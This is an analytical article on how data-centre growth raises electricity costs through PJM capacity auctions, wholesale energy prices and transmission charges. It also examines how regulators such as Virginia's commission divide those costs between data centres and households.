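The forecasts may be far too high. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) criticises utility requests totalling 32 gigawatts of new data-centre demand by 2028. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, this would cost developers about $960 billion. The office also points out that PJM's expected growth was about as large as other forecasters' estimates for the whole country.

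PJM has since tightened its rules and, according to Lahvis and colleagues, now treats a new large customer as firm only if it needs at least 50 MW, has made a financial commitment, and has a service, construction or long-term supply agreement. PJM may leave the others out of the forecast it uses for the auction. It has also commissioned an independent forecast for 2027 to 2047. Stover and Patria (2026), in *Charles River Associates Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology*, describe how they check a count of individual projects against an estimate for the whole market.

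Better forecasts should reduce the risk of buying capacity that nobody needs, but they would not necessarily have lowered the price in the latest auction. That auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 MW short of its target. The price on the demand curve stays at its maximum until supply reaches 99% of the target, so PJM could have cut its forecast by more than 5,000 MW and still paid the same price for the same plants. Rejecting a few doubtful projects would therefore have saved customers nothing in that auction. The monitor removes all the data centres from its calculation, which reduces demand enough to lower the price.

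If a project fails after the main auction, PJM can adjust its purchases in three smaller auctions before the delivery year. These do not lower the price already set in the main auction.

### The price cap

The price in the last three auctions was the highest that PJM's rules allowed. In January 2025, PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed on a maximum price of about $325 per MW-day and a minimum of about $175 for the next two auctions. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of the PJM states asked for the limits to cover two more auctions, according to Beer and colleagues. PJM applied the limits again that July.

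The maximum price varied slightly because PJM fixed it at $256.75 per MW of a plant's rated capacity, then divided by the accreditation of a reference gas plant, which changes each year. An accreditation of 79% gives $325, and 77% gives $333.44. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) calls the conversion a mistake because the agreement had set the limit in accredited megawatts.

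The same report estimates that with 5% more demand than in the actual auction, the 2025/26 total would have been $16.1 billion under a $325 cap, or about $24.8 billion under the higher limit PJM had proposed.

PJM also estimated that, without a cap, the price in the actual auctions would have been $388.57 for 2026/27, $529.80 for 2027/28 and $554.72 for 2028/29, with higher prices in some zones. The monitor estimates that the cap saved $3.2 billion in the first auction, as Utility Dive reported, and $9.9 billion in the second. PJM estimates that it saved $13.3 billion in the third.

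The cap therefore explains much of the fall in the data centres' measured cost, from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion. The monitor's figures imply that capacity in the latest auction would have cost $10.1 billion without data centres. If that total had been the same without a cap, the data centres' measured cost would have been $19.6 billion, about three times the published figure. This is only a rough estimate, because owners might have made different offers in an uncapped auction.

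The minimum price may also have reduced the measured effect. The minimum for 2026/27 was about $177. At that price, all the capacity on offer would have cost $8.7 billion, close to the monitor's $8.9 billion for an auction without data centres. If the monitor kept the minimum in its rerun, the price could not have fallen much further.

PJM warns that a price cap can discourage investment, and the July auction attracted only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades. In PJM's simulation, however, removing the cap would have secured only 77 MW more, at an extra cost of $13.3 billion. High prices may still persuade owners to build or keep plants for later years, but Lahvis and colleagues doubt that a price guaranteed for one year is enough when permits, equipment and future demand are uncertain. PJM is preparing to buy new supply separately.

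### Why the causes add up to more than the whole

The first jump in price is the hardest to attribute because several things changed at once. PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Presentation* (2024) lists a 3,243 MW increase in forecast demand, a rise in the reserve margin from 14.7% to 17.8%, new ways of modelling risk and accrediting plants, and a different demand curve. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, also rejoined the auction after meeting its capacity needs outside it for a period.

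In autumn 2024, the monitor tested these rules by changing them and clearing the auction again. It found that the new accreditation and risk rules had raised the total by 49.1%, which is about $4.8 billion of the $14.7 billion. It attributed another $7.6 billion to three further choices taken together:

- PJM allowed some wind, solar and storage owners to stay out of the auction.
- It left out two plants near Baltimore that were running past their planned retirement.
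- It rated gas plants on their summer output, although they can produce more in winter.

Adding the $9.3 billion that the monitor later attributed to data centres brings the total to $21.7 billion, which is more than both the auction's total cost of $14.7 billion and its $12.5 billion increase on the year before.

The monitor's public explanations changed along with its tests. *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring* (Bowring, 2024), by the monitor's president, includes an attached report that attributes the extreme prices to flawed rules and says they "were not primarily a result of the fundamentals". By June 2025 the monitor blamed data centres almost entirely. Both sets of calculations can be right, but neither shows what share of the increase each cause produced.

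A small example shows why. Suppose an auction would cost the following amounts, in billions of dollars.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without data centres | 2 | 4 |
| With data centres | 5 | 15 |

The total rises by 13, from 2 to 15. Without the data centres, it would be 4, so they appear to cause 11 of the increase. Without the rule change, it would be 5, so the new rules appear to cause 10. These figures add up to 21, more than the actual increase, because both include the same 8. Data centres alone add 3 and the new rules alone add 2. The other 8 arises only when both are present, because together they use up the spare capacity, so removing either one eliminates it.

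One way to divide the increase is to average each cause's contribution over the two possible orders. Data centres add 3 if they come first and 11 if they come second, an average of 7. The rule change adds 2 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 6. The two averages add up to the full increase of 13. Averaging treats both causes alike, but this is a convention, and no experiment could show that it gives the true division.

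Beer and colleagues used this method to explain the rise from $29 to $270 per MW-day, averaging over every order of five causes.

| Cause | Change in price per MW-day |
|---|---|
| Higher peak demand | +$121 |
| Retirements exceeding new supply | +$89 |
| Reserve, accreditation and other rule changes | +$82 |
| Lower assumed cost of a new plant, and Dominion's return | −$50 |

Beer and colleagues conclude that demand growth caused about half of the net increase, which equals 41% of the total upward pressure. They attribute about 93% of the demand growth to data centres. The Data Center Coalition, which funded the work, benefits from a low estimate. The researchers had to reconstruct the auction from public data and fill some gaps with assumptions, and their model leaves out the bids for individual plants.

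Their result and the monitor's 63% measure different things, so one does not simply correct the other. Beer and colleagues examined why the price was higher than a year earlier, so their demand figure covers only 3.2 gigawatts of growth. The monitor estimated what the auction would have cost without any data centres, including those that had operated for years. Its estimate is useful to anyone deciding whether to move data centres into a separate auction, as the monitor recommends, but it does not mean that other causes produced only the remaining 37%.

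PJM accepts the monitor's simulations of the rule changes but disputes the conclusions. It says the new accreditation and risk rules accounted for less than 20% of the loss of spare capacity, about 2.7 gigawatts, even though they raised the cost by 49%. PJM was defending its own rules, but the comparison is fair and applies equally to data centres. A cause can account for little of the shortage but much of the cost when the monitor removes it last. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the missed target to both a surge in data-centre demand and supply-chain problems.

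### From auction totals to household bills

According to the monitor's latest update, existing and forecast data centres added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale price through the capacity market from January to July 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). That was 9% of the total price. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about an extra $9.40 a month if its supplier passed on the full amount at the same rate for every kWh.

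The monitor appears to have calculated the update's figure of $10.48 per MWh by dividing its existing auction estimates by the electricity sold, so the update adds no new evidence about the size of the effect. PJM's wholesale bill of $56.7 billion, at $116.53 per MWh, implies sales of about 487 million MWh. At $10.48 per MWh, those sales come to $5.1 billion, the same total as five months of the 2025/26 estimate plus two months of the 2026/27 estimate. With the lower 2026/27 estimate in force since June, the same household's share would be closer to $8 a month.

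These figures cover only capacity costs, not any effect of data centres on energy prices and transmission charges. Capacity made up about 16% of PJM's $67 billion wholesale cost in 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026).

They also assume that everyone pays the auction price, but not everyone does. PJM says its $16.4 billion total is not what customers will pay, because many suppliers own power plants or have already contracted for capacity. Suppose a utility needs 1,000 MW and owns 900 MW. If the price rises from $30 to $270 per MW-day, the utility pays $88 million more a year for capacity, but its own plants earn $79 million more. If regulators credit those earnings to customers, bills need to rise by only $9 million. If a separate company owns the plants and sells at the auction price, customers pay the full $88 million increase.

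Some utilities avoid the auction by showing PJM that they have enough capacity of their own. They committed about 10,900 MW for 2028/29, which the $16.4 billion excludes. Lahvis and colleagues write that suppliers in states with full retail competition, such as New Jersey, effectively cannot use this option. New Jersey's suppliers buy nearly all their capacity at auction, and average bills there rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. Beer and colleagues cite an analysis that found large rate increases in Pennsylvania and Maryland but only a minor effect on customers of Dominion, which owns power plants. The $9.40 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a New Jersey household fully exposed to auction prices, but probably much too high for one in Northern Virginia, where the data centres are most concentrated.

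## Wholesale energy prices and transmission lines

Data centres can also raise bills through the hourly price of energy and the cost of new transmission lines. Both are harder to measure than capacity costs because no single auction records them.

### How added demand raises the energy price

Suppose a region uses 50,000 MW in a certain hour, and the market price is $40 per MWh, set by the most expensive plant running. Data centres then add 1,000 MW, and the grid operator has to call on a plant that costs $42 per MWh. The data centres pay $42,000 for the hour, but everyone else also pays $2 more per MWh, a total of $100,000 that goes to the plants that were already running.

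How much extra demand raises the wholesale price depends on which plants are still idle. In *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated the running costs of 3,368 American fossil-fuel units. In 2025, coal units averaged $31 per MWh, gas units $47 and oil units $356. Another 1,000 MW of demand may hardly change the price on a mild night, because many idle gas plants have similar costs, but on a hot evening it may require an oil-fired unit.

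Kay and colleagues simulated every hour from 2021 to September 2025, with and without data centres. They found that existing data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average. By late 2025, the increase was about $0.50 to $2.00 per MWh, or at most 0.2 cents per kWh. The range is wide mainly because operators don't publish how heavily they use their sites.

In one of the middle scenarios, data centres increased power plants' production costs by $21.8 billion over the whole period and their profits by $12.6 billion. Of that added profit, $7.0 billion arose in areas without a wholesale market, where regulators would normally return it to customers. The remaining $5.6 billion is closer to a true transfer to plant owners from electricity buyers, including the data centres themselves.

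### Why the increase can be local

Wholesale electricity prices differ from place to place because transmission lines can carry only so much power. Suppose a city can import up to 5,000 MW at $30 per MWh, while power from its own plants costs $70. As long as imports cover its demand, the city pays about $30. Once the lines are full, a condition called congestion, a local plant has to meet any further demand, and the city's price rises to $70 while the price outside stays at $30. Grid operators calculate a separate price for each node, a point where power enters or leaves the grid.

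In Kay and colleagues' middle scenarios, data centres added about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%, to wholesale prices in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas. They added less than $1 in Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres but has also built new power plants quickly. The Virginia figure is probably too high, because the model holds power flows between regions at their actual levels. Virginia imports much of its power, but in the model, local plants have to supply every extra MWh. Removing the limits on trade within larger regions substantially reduced the effect in Virginia and the Carolinas, but some neighbouring areas paid more.

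### How customers share the cost of transmission

Transmission owners recover the cost of their lines through regulated charges, which usually depend on how much power customers draw when the whole system is at its peak. In Texas, the charge is based on demand at four moments, the highest peaks of June, July, August and September:

> charge per MW = yearly cost of the lines ÷ average system demand at the four peaks

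A household might average 1 kilowatt over the year but draw 2 kilowatts at the four peaks, when its air conditioning is on. A data centre that draws constant power all year would pay half as much per kWh as the household. If it switched to its own generators during the peaks, it could avoid most of the charge and still use the lines for the rest of the year. A 2025 state law requires a review of the method.

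In PJM, customers of the utility that built a local line pay for it, while customers in several states may share the cost of a regional line. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's consumer advocate, argues in a complaint that PJM's cost-sharing formula unfairly makes Maryland customers pay for regional lines needed mainly because of data centres clustered elsewhere.

### The Texas study

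*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces both costs to household bills. The researchers, from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, studied 371 data-centre projects in Texas with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, of which about 8 GW was already operating. They assumed that the sites would run at 90% of full power on average, and did the analysis in four steps.

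1. A planning model placed the projects on a simplified map of the Texas grid with 182 nodes and found the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and lines to serve them. It covered May to October and used the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.
2. The same model calculated prices every three hours, with and without the data centres. The difference in the average price is the wholesale effect.
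3. A second model, an artificial but realistic network with 2,751 nodes, tested what would happen if each line or transformer failed in turn. The researchers then priced the upgrades needed to prevent the overloads that data centres caused.
4. They divided the yearly cost of the upgrades among customers according to demand at the four summer peaks.

With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, which adds 1.12 cents per kWh. The upgrades cost $32.4 billion, or $2.72 billion a year over 40 years at 8% interest. This works out to about $22,800 per MW, so the household described above would pay about $46 a year, or 0.52 cents per kWh. The total increase is 1.64 cents per kWh, 68% of it from wholesale prices. A home using 1,150 kWh in a summer month would pay about $19 more.

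| Case | Household increase, cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 |
| Developers can build gas plants beside every data centre | 0.92 |
| Data centres pay no share of the transmission upgrades | 1.87 |
| Weather of 2019 to 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 |
| Gas costs half as much | 1.11 |
| Gas costs 50% more | 1.56 |

The results depend most on where new gas plants can be built. In the main case, gas capacity can expand only where gas plants already exist, and 35% of the data-centre demand is at nodes without one. Allowing gas plants beside every data centre cuts the wholesale effect from 1.12 to 0.46 cents, but the transmission charge falls only from 0.52 to 0.45 cents. This would require 26.9 GW of new gas plants beside data centres by 2030, which looks optimistic given the long wait for turbines.

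Leaving data centres out of the transmission charge moves about $820 million a year in costs from them to other customers, without changing what the transmission system costs. Data centres that avoided drawing grid power during all four demand peaks would shift costs similarly, although the grid might then need fewer upgrades.

Most of the wholesale price increase remains even if fewer data centres are built. The increase is 0.67, 0.71 and 0.76 cents with 25, 50 and 75% of the full demand, compared with 1.12 cents with all of it. A quarter of the demand therefore causes 60% of the increase. Once the system needs new plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them, whether it needs a few or many. Zhou and colleagues do not give transmission charges for these smaller build-outs, so the total effect on households could shrink more than the wholesale effect does.

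### What the Texas estimate leaves out

The main estimate probably understates the wholesale effect. It caps prices at $5,000 per MWh, the legal maximum in Texas, but in the model new plants recover much of their construction cost during a few hours when prices go higher. Investors would be unlikely to build the plants without that revenue. Without the cap, the increase with 2023 weather would be $24 to $27 per MWh instead of about $11.

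Texas pays plants extra when reserves run low, and Zhou and colleagues also simulated that rule. Under it, the wholesale effect was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather, but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years. Adding about half a cent for transmission gives a household increase of roughly 3 cents in most years, nearly double the headline figure.

The headline estimate also averages prices as if households used the same amount of power at every hour. Weighting prices by when existing customers use electricity raises the wholesale effect from 1.12 to 1.53 cents, which would bring the total to about 2.05 cents.

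The study may overstate the increase in other customers' transmission costs. It divides only the cost of new upgrades, but data centres would also help pay for existing lines. They would account for about 30% of demand at the four peaks, so if existing lines cost a hypothetical $4 billion a year, data centres would take over about $1.2 billion of that. This would offset nearly two thirds of the $1.9 billion that other customers would pay for the upgrades.

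The split between wholesale and transmission costs is uncertain because the two models differ widely on the cost of new lines. The planning model adds lines costing $140 million a year, compared with $2.72 billion in the more detailed network model. With costs closer to the second figure, the planning model would probably have included fewer lines and more power plants near the data centres. The researchers also did not recalculate market prices on the upgraded network.

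The study also excludes winter, although Texas had its worst recent blackout in February 2021. It excludes unexpected plant failures and assumes that every project is built, takes all its power from the grid and never reduces its demand to help the system. Households on fixed-price contracts would not pay more until they renewed. The 1.64 cents is therefore one scenario among many, not a forecast of bills.

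### Why other models give different answers

EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) examines what would happen if demand grew faster than the agency's forecast and nobody built extra plants in time. In its Texas scenario, demand grows 50% faster than forecast, which adds roughly 9% to demand in 2027 and raises the wholesale price by $37 per MWh, from a forecast of about $47. In PJM, where demand also grows 50% faster than forecast, the price rises by only $2.60 per MWh.

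The difference between Texas and PJM comes mainly from their connections to other grids and their spare power plants. Texas has few connections, so it must run its most expensive units on late-summer evenings with little wind. PJM can import power and has more idle coal and gas plants. The Texas result is a useful warning about rapid growth in demand, but it does not measure the effect of data centres, because its baseline forecast already includes many of them.

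Kay and colleagues also modelled the period to 2028, allowing for power plants that developers had already planned. They found that wholesale prices could rise by about 20% with a moderate build-out and 50% if every proposed data centre opened and ran at full power. The second case is very unlikely and would leave the grid short of power in many hours.

| Model | Comparison | New power plants | Wholesale price increase |
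|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, Texas, 2027 | Faster growth against the forecast | None beyond the forecast | 79% |
| EIA, PJM, 2027 | Faster growth against the forecast | None beyond the forecast | 4% |
| Kay and colleagues, United States, 2028 | With and without data centres | Those already expected | 20 to 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Texas, 2030 | With and without data centres | The cheapest combination | 43% |

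The Texas results are consistent with each other. A 9% increase in demand that arrives before new plants are built can raise prices more than 38.9 GW of demand that the grid has years to prepare for. The small effect that Kay and colleagues found in Texas up to 2025 therefore does not rule out larger price increases if demand starts to grow faster than new plants can be built. Such a shortfall now looks less likely for 2027 than when EIA ran its analysis. Texas has paused new data-centre connections, and a later EIA forecast reported by the Arizona Daily Star has national electricity use growing by under 2% in 2027, compared with 2.5% in the February forecast.

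A Carnegie Mellon University model projects that electricity costs in central and northern Virginia will rise by more than 25% by 2030, the largest increase in any region it covers. A passage quoted in *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, a sceptical AEI commentary, attributes the increase to more than 25 GW of old coal plants staying open to meet demand. The projection therefore depends on cheaper plants not replacing them.

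Wholesale energy is only part of a household bill, so retail prices rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. Kay and colleagues assume that energy makes up half the retail price, so a 20 to 50% wholesale increase would raise retail prices by 10 to 25%. In an interview for *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham puts the supply part of a bill at 30 to 50%. At 30%, the same wholesale increase would raise retail prices by 6 to 15%.

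### Adding up the lines built for data centres

Some researchers search utilities' plans for lines that serve only data centres, rather than using models. *Connection Costs*, a 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, found 130 such projects approved in seven PJM states in 2024, at a total cost of $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 projects costing $1.99 billion, and Ohio had 37 costing $1.30 billion. Utilities described only six of the 130 as paid for by the data centre customer.

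Jacobs, who wrote the brief, explains its method in a blog post, *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* (2025). The post starts with a utility's presentation about a single customer in Maryland that wanted 300 MW as soon as possible. A second slide lists works costing $20.8 million and $14.6 million, each with a tracking number. The same tracking numbers appear in PJM's regional plan, and the utility can then include the costs in its federally regulated transmission rates. By the time the state commission sets retail rates, the costs have been merged into one total that no longer shows which customer needed the line.

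A utility's stated reason for a project is strong evidence of what caused it, and it requires no estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but it is much weaker evidence about bills. The $4.36 billion is a construction cost, which customers pay off over decades. At 12% a year for return, depreciation, taxes and upkeep, it comes to about $520 million a year. That is $8 a year for each of the 65 million people PJM serves, if they paid all of it. In Virginia, the cost would be about $27 per resident. Businesses and data centres pay part of these amounts, so households would pay less.

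The group's press release, *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025), gives the construction total alongside the $9.3 billion in capacity costs that the market monitor attributed to data centres. The capacity figure covers a single year, so adding the two would greatly exaggerate what customers pay that year. But the yearly cost of connections grows as utilities build more, and Jacobs found another $2.5 billion of projects in early plans for 2025.

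The tally also leaves out what data centres pay in transmission charges. At 12%, the Maryland connection costs about $4.2 million a year. If the customer draws the full 300 MW at the peak, an annual charge of about $14,000 per MW would cover that cost. Any charge above that would help pay for the rest of the grid.

That contribution may not reach households. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a Pennsylvania utility, Duquesne Light, which told regulators that revenue from data centres lowers rates only for its largest customers. The count may also be too low, because it covers lines that serve a single customer and omits regional lines that several data centres made necessary.

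### Comparing prices near data centres with those elsewhere

Bloomberg's September 2025 analysis, *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring*, found that wholesale electricity prices at some nodes near data centres were 267% higher in April 2025 than in April 2020. Senator Elizabeth Warren later said that electricity bills near large data centres had risen by as much as 267%. McCullough, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated her claim mostly false because the figure refers to what utilities pay for power, not what households pay.

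If wholesale energy made up 2 cents of a 12-cent retail price, a 267% increase in the wholesale price would raise the total by 45%, to about 17.3 cents. Most residents would see a smaller rise, since electricity suppliers usually pay an average price across a zone rather than the price at the nearest node. The national average residential price rose 42% in five years, and the steepest increases were not all near data centres. Prices rose 73% in Maine, where Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues point to the cost of repairing storm damage.

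The 267% figure is also an extreme value, and April 2020 is a poor baseline because demand and gas prices were unusually low during the first pandemic lockdowns. Comparing different places at the same time is fairer. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite data showing that local wholesale prices are up to 20% higher near data centres than in places more than 150 miles away. Data centres could be raising prices by congesting transmission lines, but developers also prefer sites near large cities, where prices may already have been higher.

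Comparisons between places can also miss part of the effect, because a price increase that reaches every place does not show up as a difference between them. When Zhou and colleagues placed 5 GW of data centres at six sites in Texas and let the grid expand, the average price across the system rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh wherever the demand was.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* reports that the total cost of wholesale power rose from $77.78 per MWh in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. The market monitor estimates that data centres added about $10 per MWh through capacity costs, less than a fifth of that $59 increase. Data centres also raised energy prices, but so did gas, and a winter storm disrupted gas supplies in early 2026.

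### The industry's reply

Beer and colleagues, whose work the Data Center Coalition funded, say that no quantitative study has found that other customers subsidised data centres in the past. They agree that data centres can pay for their own transmission connections and that regulators may need new rules to ensure this. In doing so, they accept much of the Union of Concerned Scientists' argument. For lines that many customers use, they argue that a single customer's share of the cost is hard to identify, and that a line built for one data centre may later benefit others. Regulators could charge the data centre first and refund part of the money if that happens.

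Even without a subsidy, a data centre that pays the full market price for energy can push that price up for everyone else. Beer and colleagues accept this, comparing it to house prices rising when demand outpaces supply, but they say the effect is often temporary because higher prices encourage new supply.

The Texas study only partly supports that view. In its planning model, every plant and line worth building by 2030 gets built, and prices are still higher than they would be without data centres. But Texas would eventually need new plants anyway, so data centres may bring forward some price increases that customers would have faced later.

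## How costs are divided between data centres and households

Utility commissions try to divide costs among customer classes by cost causation, the principle that customers should pay for the costs they cause. Most of a grid's equipment serves everyone, so commissions need a formula to divide its cost, and several reasonable formulas give different bills.

### The three steps of a cost-of-service study

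Utilities usually propose a split based on a cost-of-service study. Beer and colleagues describe three steps.

1. **Function.** The utility sorts its costs by what they pay for: generation, transmission, distribution, or customer services such as billing.
2. **Classification.** It then sorts them by what makes them grow. Fuel costs grow with the energy customers use, the cost of lines mostly with their peak demand, and billing costs with the number of customers.
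3. **Allocation.** It divides each type of cost among the classes using a matching measure, such as each class's share of energy use.

Allocation causes the most argument, because there are several ways to measure a customer class's demand. Coincident peak is the class's demand in the hour when demand on the whole system is highest. Class peak is the class's own highest demand, whenever it occurs. Some analysts also allocate part of the cost of power lines according to each class's total energy use, since the lines are useful all year.

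Suppose a utility has to recover $100 million a year in transmission costs from three classes.

| Method | Households | Data centres | Other businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident peak | 2,500 MW, $50 million | 1,000 MW, $20 million | 1,500 MW, $30 million |
| Class peak | 3,000 MW, $48 million | 1,000 MW, $16 million | 2,250 MW, $36 million |
| Energy | 10 TWh, $40 million | 7 TWh, $28 million | 8 TWh, $32 million |

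Data centres pay $16 million for their use of the grid when costs are divided by demand at the system's peak (the coincident peak method), and $28 million for the same use when costs are divided by total energy consumed. Because their demand is steady, they pay the least under the peak method and the most under the energy method. A household using 1,000 kWh a month pays $5 a month for transmission under the coincident peak method and $4 under the energy method.

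As with the Texas transmission charge, data centres can lower their share by avoiding the peak. If they drew only 500 MW from the grid at the peak hour and the utility had already built the lines, their bill would fall to $11 million and the households' bill would rise to about $56 million. Basing the shares on an average of more peaks makes this harder, because the data centres have to predict and avoid all of them.

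Each party to a rate case tends to favour the method of dividing costs that lowers its own share. An article from the University of Florida warns that average households may have nobody to argue for them at this stage, while data centres can send advocates. Courts rarely overturn the commission's choice of method.

### How households can pay more under an accepted formula

If data-centre demand in the example doubles to 2,000 MW and the lines needed to serve it add another $100 million a year, the households' share under the coincident-peak method falls from 50% to 42%, but their payment rises from $50 million to $83 million. The data centres' payment rises from $20 million to $67 million, and this $47 million increase covers less than half of the cost they added.

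This is a cost shift by Beer and colleagues' own definition, because other customers pay for lines that the new load made necessary. An ordinary cost-of-service study could easily miss it, because each class pays in proportion to its demand at the peak, regardless of whose arrival required the new lines.

For *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, hired the consultancy E3 to check whether data centres were paying their share of costs. E3 found that they were paying their full cost of service and that current rates assigned costs to the customers responsible for them. It found no past or present shift of costs to households or small businesses.

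JLARC still expected data-centre growth to raise household bills. It projected that a typical Dominion customer could pay $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission by 2040, after adjusting for inflation. It attributed the increase to the cost of new plants and lines, tighter energy supplies and greater exposure to price spikes on imported power. JLARC suggested a separate customer class for data centres, new ways of allocating costs and more frequent changes to rates. These measures could limit how much of the construction cost households pay, but would protect them less from higher market prices.

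The finding of no past cost shift deserves weight because a public body paid for the study and Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else. But the finding applies to rates in 2024, and the data-centre industry often cites it without the projection. When the Data Center Coalition used it to answer criticism in March 2025, Utility Dive pointed out that the study also included a warning that rate structures "are not designed to account for sudden, large cost increases" caused by a few very large customers.

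### Virginia's separate class for very large customers

In November 2025, Virginia's utility commission created a rate class called GS-5 for customers that demand at least 25 MW. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes minimum payments for customers that use less power than they contracted for. A separate class makes data centres' costs easier to see, and lets the commission change their share without changing the share paid by a hospital or a small factory.

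The commission made this decision in a review of Dominion's base rates, the part of the bill that covers most of the utility's ordinary costs. Dominion had asked to increase them by $822 million in 2026, and the commission allowed $565.7 million, according to WYDaily (2025). Some members of the public objected that the household increase was mainly a subsidy for data centres. In its final order, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) replied that it tries to allocate costs appropriately across all customer classes, and that inflation had raised utilities' costs as well as everyone else's.

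### The July 2026 order on transmission costs

Dominion recovers transmission costs through a separate charge, Rider T1, which the commission adjusts every year. In 2026 the company asked to recover about $1.5 billion. At a hearing on 14 July, commission attorney Andrew Major said there was "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favour of new large customers whichever allocation method the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

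Major's statement and JLARC's finding could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. JLARC examined what data centres as a whole were paying in 2024, while Major was talking about new customers. Data centres can cover their costs on average even if the newest ones need substations that cost far more than those centres will pay.

On 31 July, the commission changed how Dominion divides its existing transmission costs and told the company to start charging large customers directly for some new equipment. Only the first change immediately affected household bills.

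From 1 September, Dominion divides the cost among customer classes according to their demand at 12 coincident peaks. The commission adjusted this method for forecast growth in large loads and for the minimum payments due to start in 2027. Without the adjustment, a data centre that had contracted for 300 MW but drew 100 MW at the peaks would count as 100 MW, but with a minimum of 85% of contracted demand, it would presumably count as 255 MW. According to Utility Dive, the commission's order cut the proposed increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94.

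The commission also told Dominion to propose a mandatory contribution in aid of construction. New or expanding large customers would pay this charge upfront for the substations and lines that connect them to the main transmission network, if that equipment would not otherwise be needed. Dominion must first subtract the transmission charges it expects to collect from the customer, as TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* explains.

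For example, if a substation and its line cost $50 million and Dominion expects to collect $35 million in charges, the customer pays $15 million upfront. If Dominion expects $50 million or more, the customer pays nothing upfront. The charges would then cover the connection, but the same money could not also pay for the shared grid. Governor Abigail Spanberger therefore overstated the case when she said that data centres would pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require.

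The governor's office also said the order would save Virginians "hundreds of millions of dollars", but did not publish a calculation. The allocation change saves a household using 1,000 kWh a month about $23.50 a year compared with Dominion's proposal. Even if all of Virginia's roughly 3.4 million households saved that much, the total would be about $80 million a year. Savings could reach the governor's figure over several years, or if the upfront payments turn out to be large.

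Amazon opposed mandatory direct charges. It wanted developers to have the right to pay for their own infrastructure in return for a faster connection, according to Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. Google also favoured voluntary payments. Dominion and the technology companies argued that the commission should give the new rate class time to work before changing anything else. It was reasonable to want evidence first, but the class would not start until 2027, and Dominion was already building for new customers.

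After the ruling, the Data Center Coalition said that large users were already paying more of the transmission costs while households' share was declining. The amount households pay can rise even as their share falls, as in the example above where data-centre demand doubles.

Consumer and environmental groups argued from cost causation, the principle that whoever causes a utility to incur an expense should pay for it. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, makes this argument in *The Virginia State Corporation Commission takes important first step*. The council's president, Chris Miller, welcomed the order but told Aton that it does not settle who pays for billions of dollars in regional lines or for the gas plants that Dominion wants to build.

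Those shared costs are harder to assign. An expert quoted in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) said local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data centre, while regional upgrades raise questions about who benefits. The Virginia commission may add some of these costs to the upfront payments or spread them across the GS-5 class, but it said this needed "a more deliberate approach". In September, Microsoft was also keeping open the option of appealing the direct charges, which it had until November to do (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*).

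### The Harvard paper and special contracts

Allocation formulas apply to customers on published rates, but some large customers negotiate their own rates. In March 2025, Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative published *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), the best-known argument that such deals make the public pay for data centres. The paper describes three ways this can happen.

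A utility can offer a data centre a confidential contract with its own price and terms, usually subject to the commission's approval. If the price is below the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from other customers in its next rate case. It has a reason to offer a low price because it profits from the new construction needed to serve the data centre.

Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data-centre rates, 40 of which concerned special contracts between utilities and data centres. Commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. They routinely kept the terms confidential, and few outside parties took part, so the utility's own figures were often the only evidence. State laws on these contracts also differ. Kansas allows a special rate on grounds such as jobs and tax revenue, while Mississippi has removed its commission's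 power to review the contracts.

**Gaps between federal and state rules**

FERC approves the formula that divides the cost of regional transmission lines among utilities, and state commissions then divide each utility's share among its customers. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of projects, citing power plant retirements and "unprecedented data center load growth", mainly in Virginia. Maryland's utilities bear about 10% of the cost and assign an average of 66% of their transmission costs to households. At those rates, Maryland households would pay about $330 million of the construction cost over several decades.

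PJM's formula has a justification, because new regional lines also make the grid more reliable for other customers. But dividing the cost according to ordinary electricity use can leave households paying for a large part of a project they would not have needed. State protections do not fully solve this. When an Ohio utility proposed long contracts for data centres, neighbouring utilities objected that PJM's formula could still pass some of the cost of unused lines to customers in other states if the data centres never opened.

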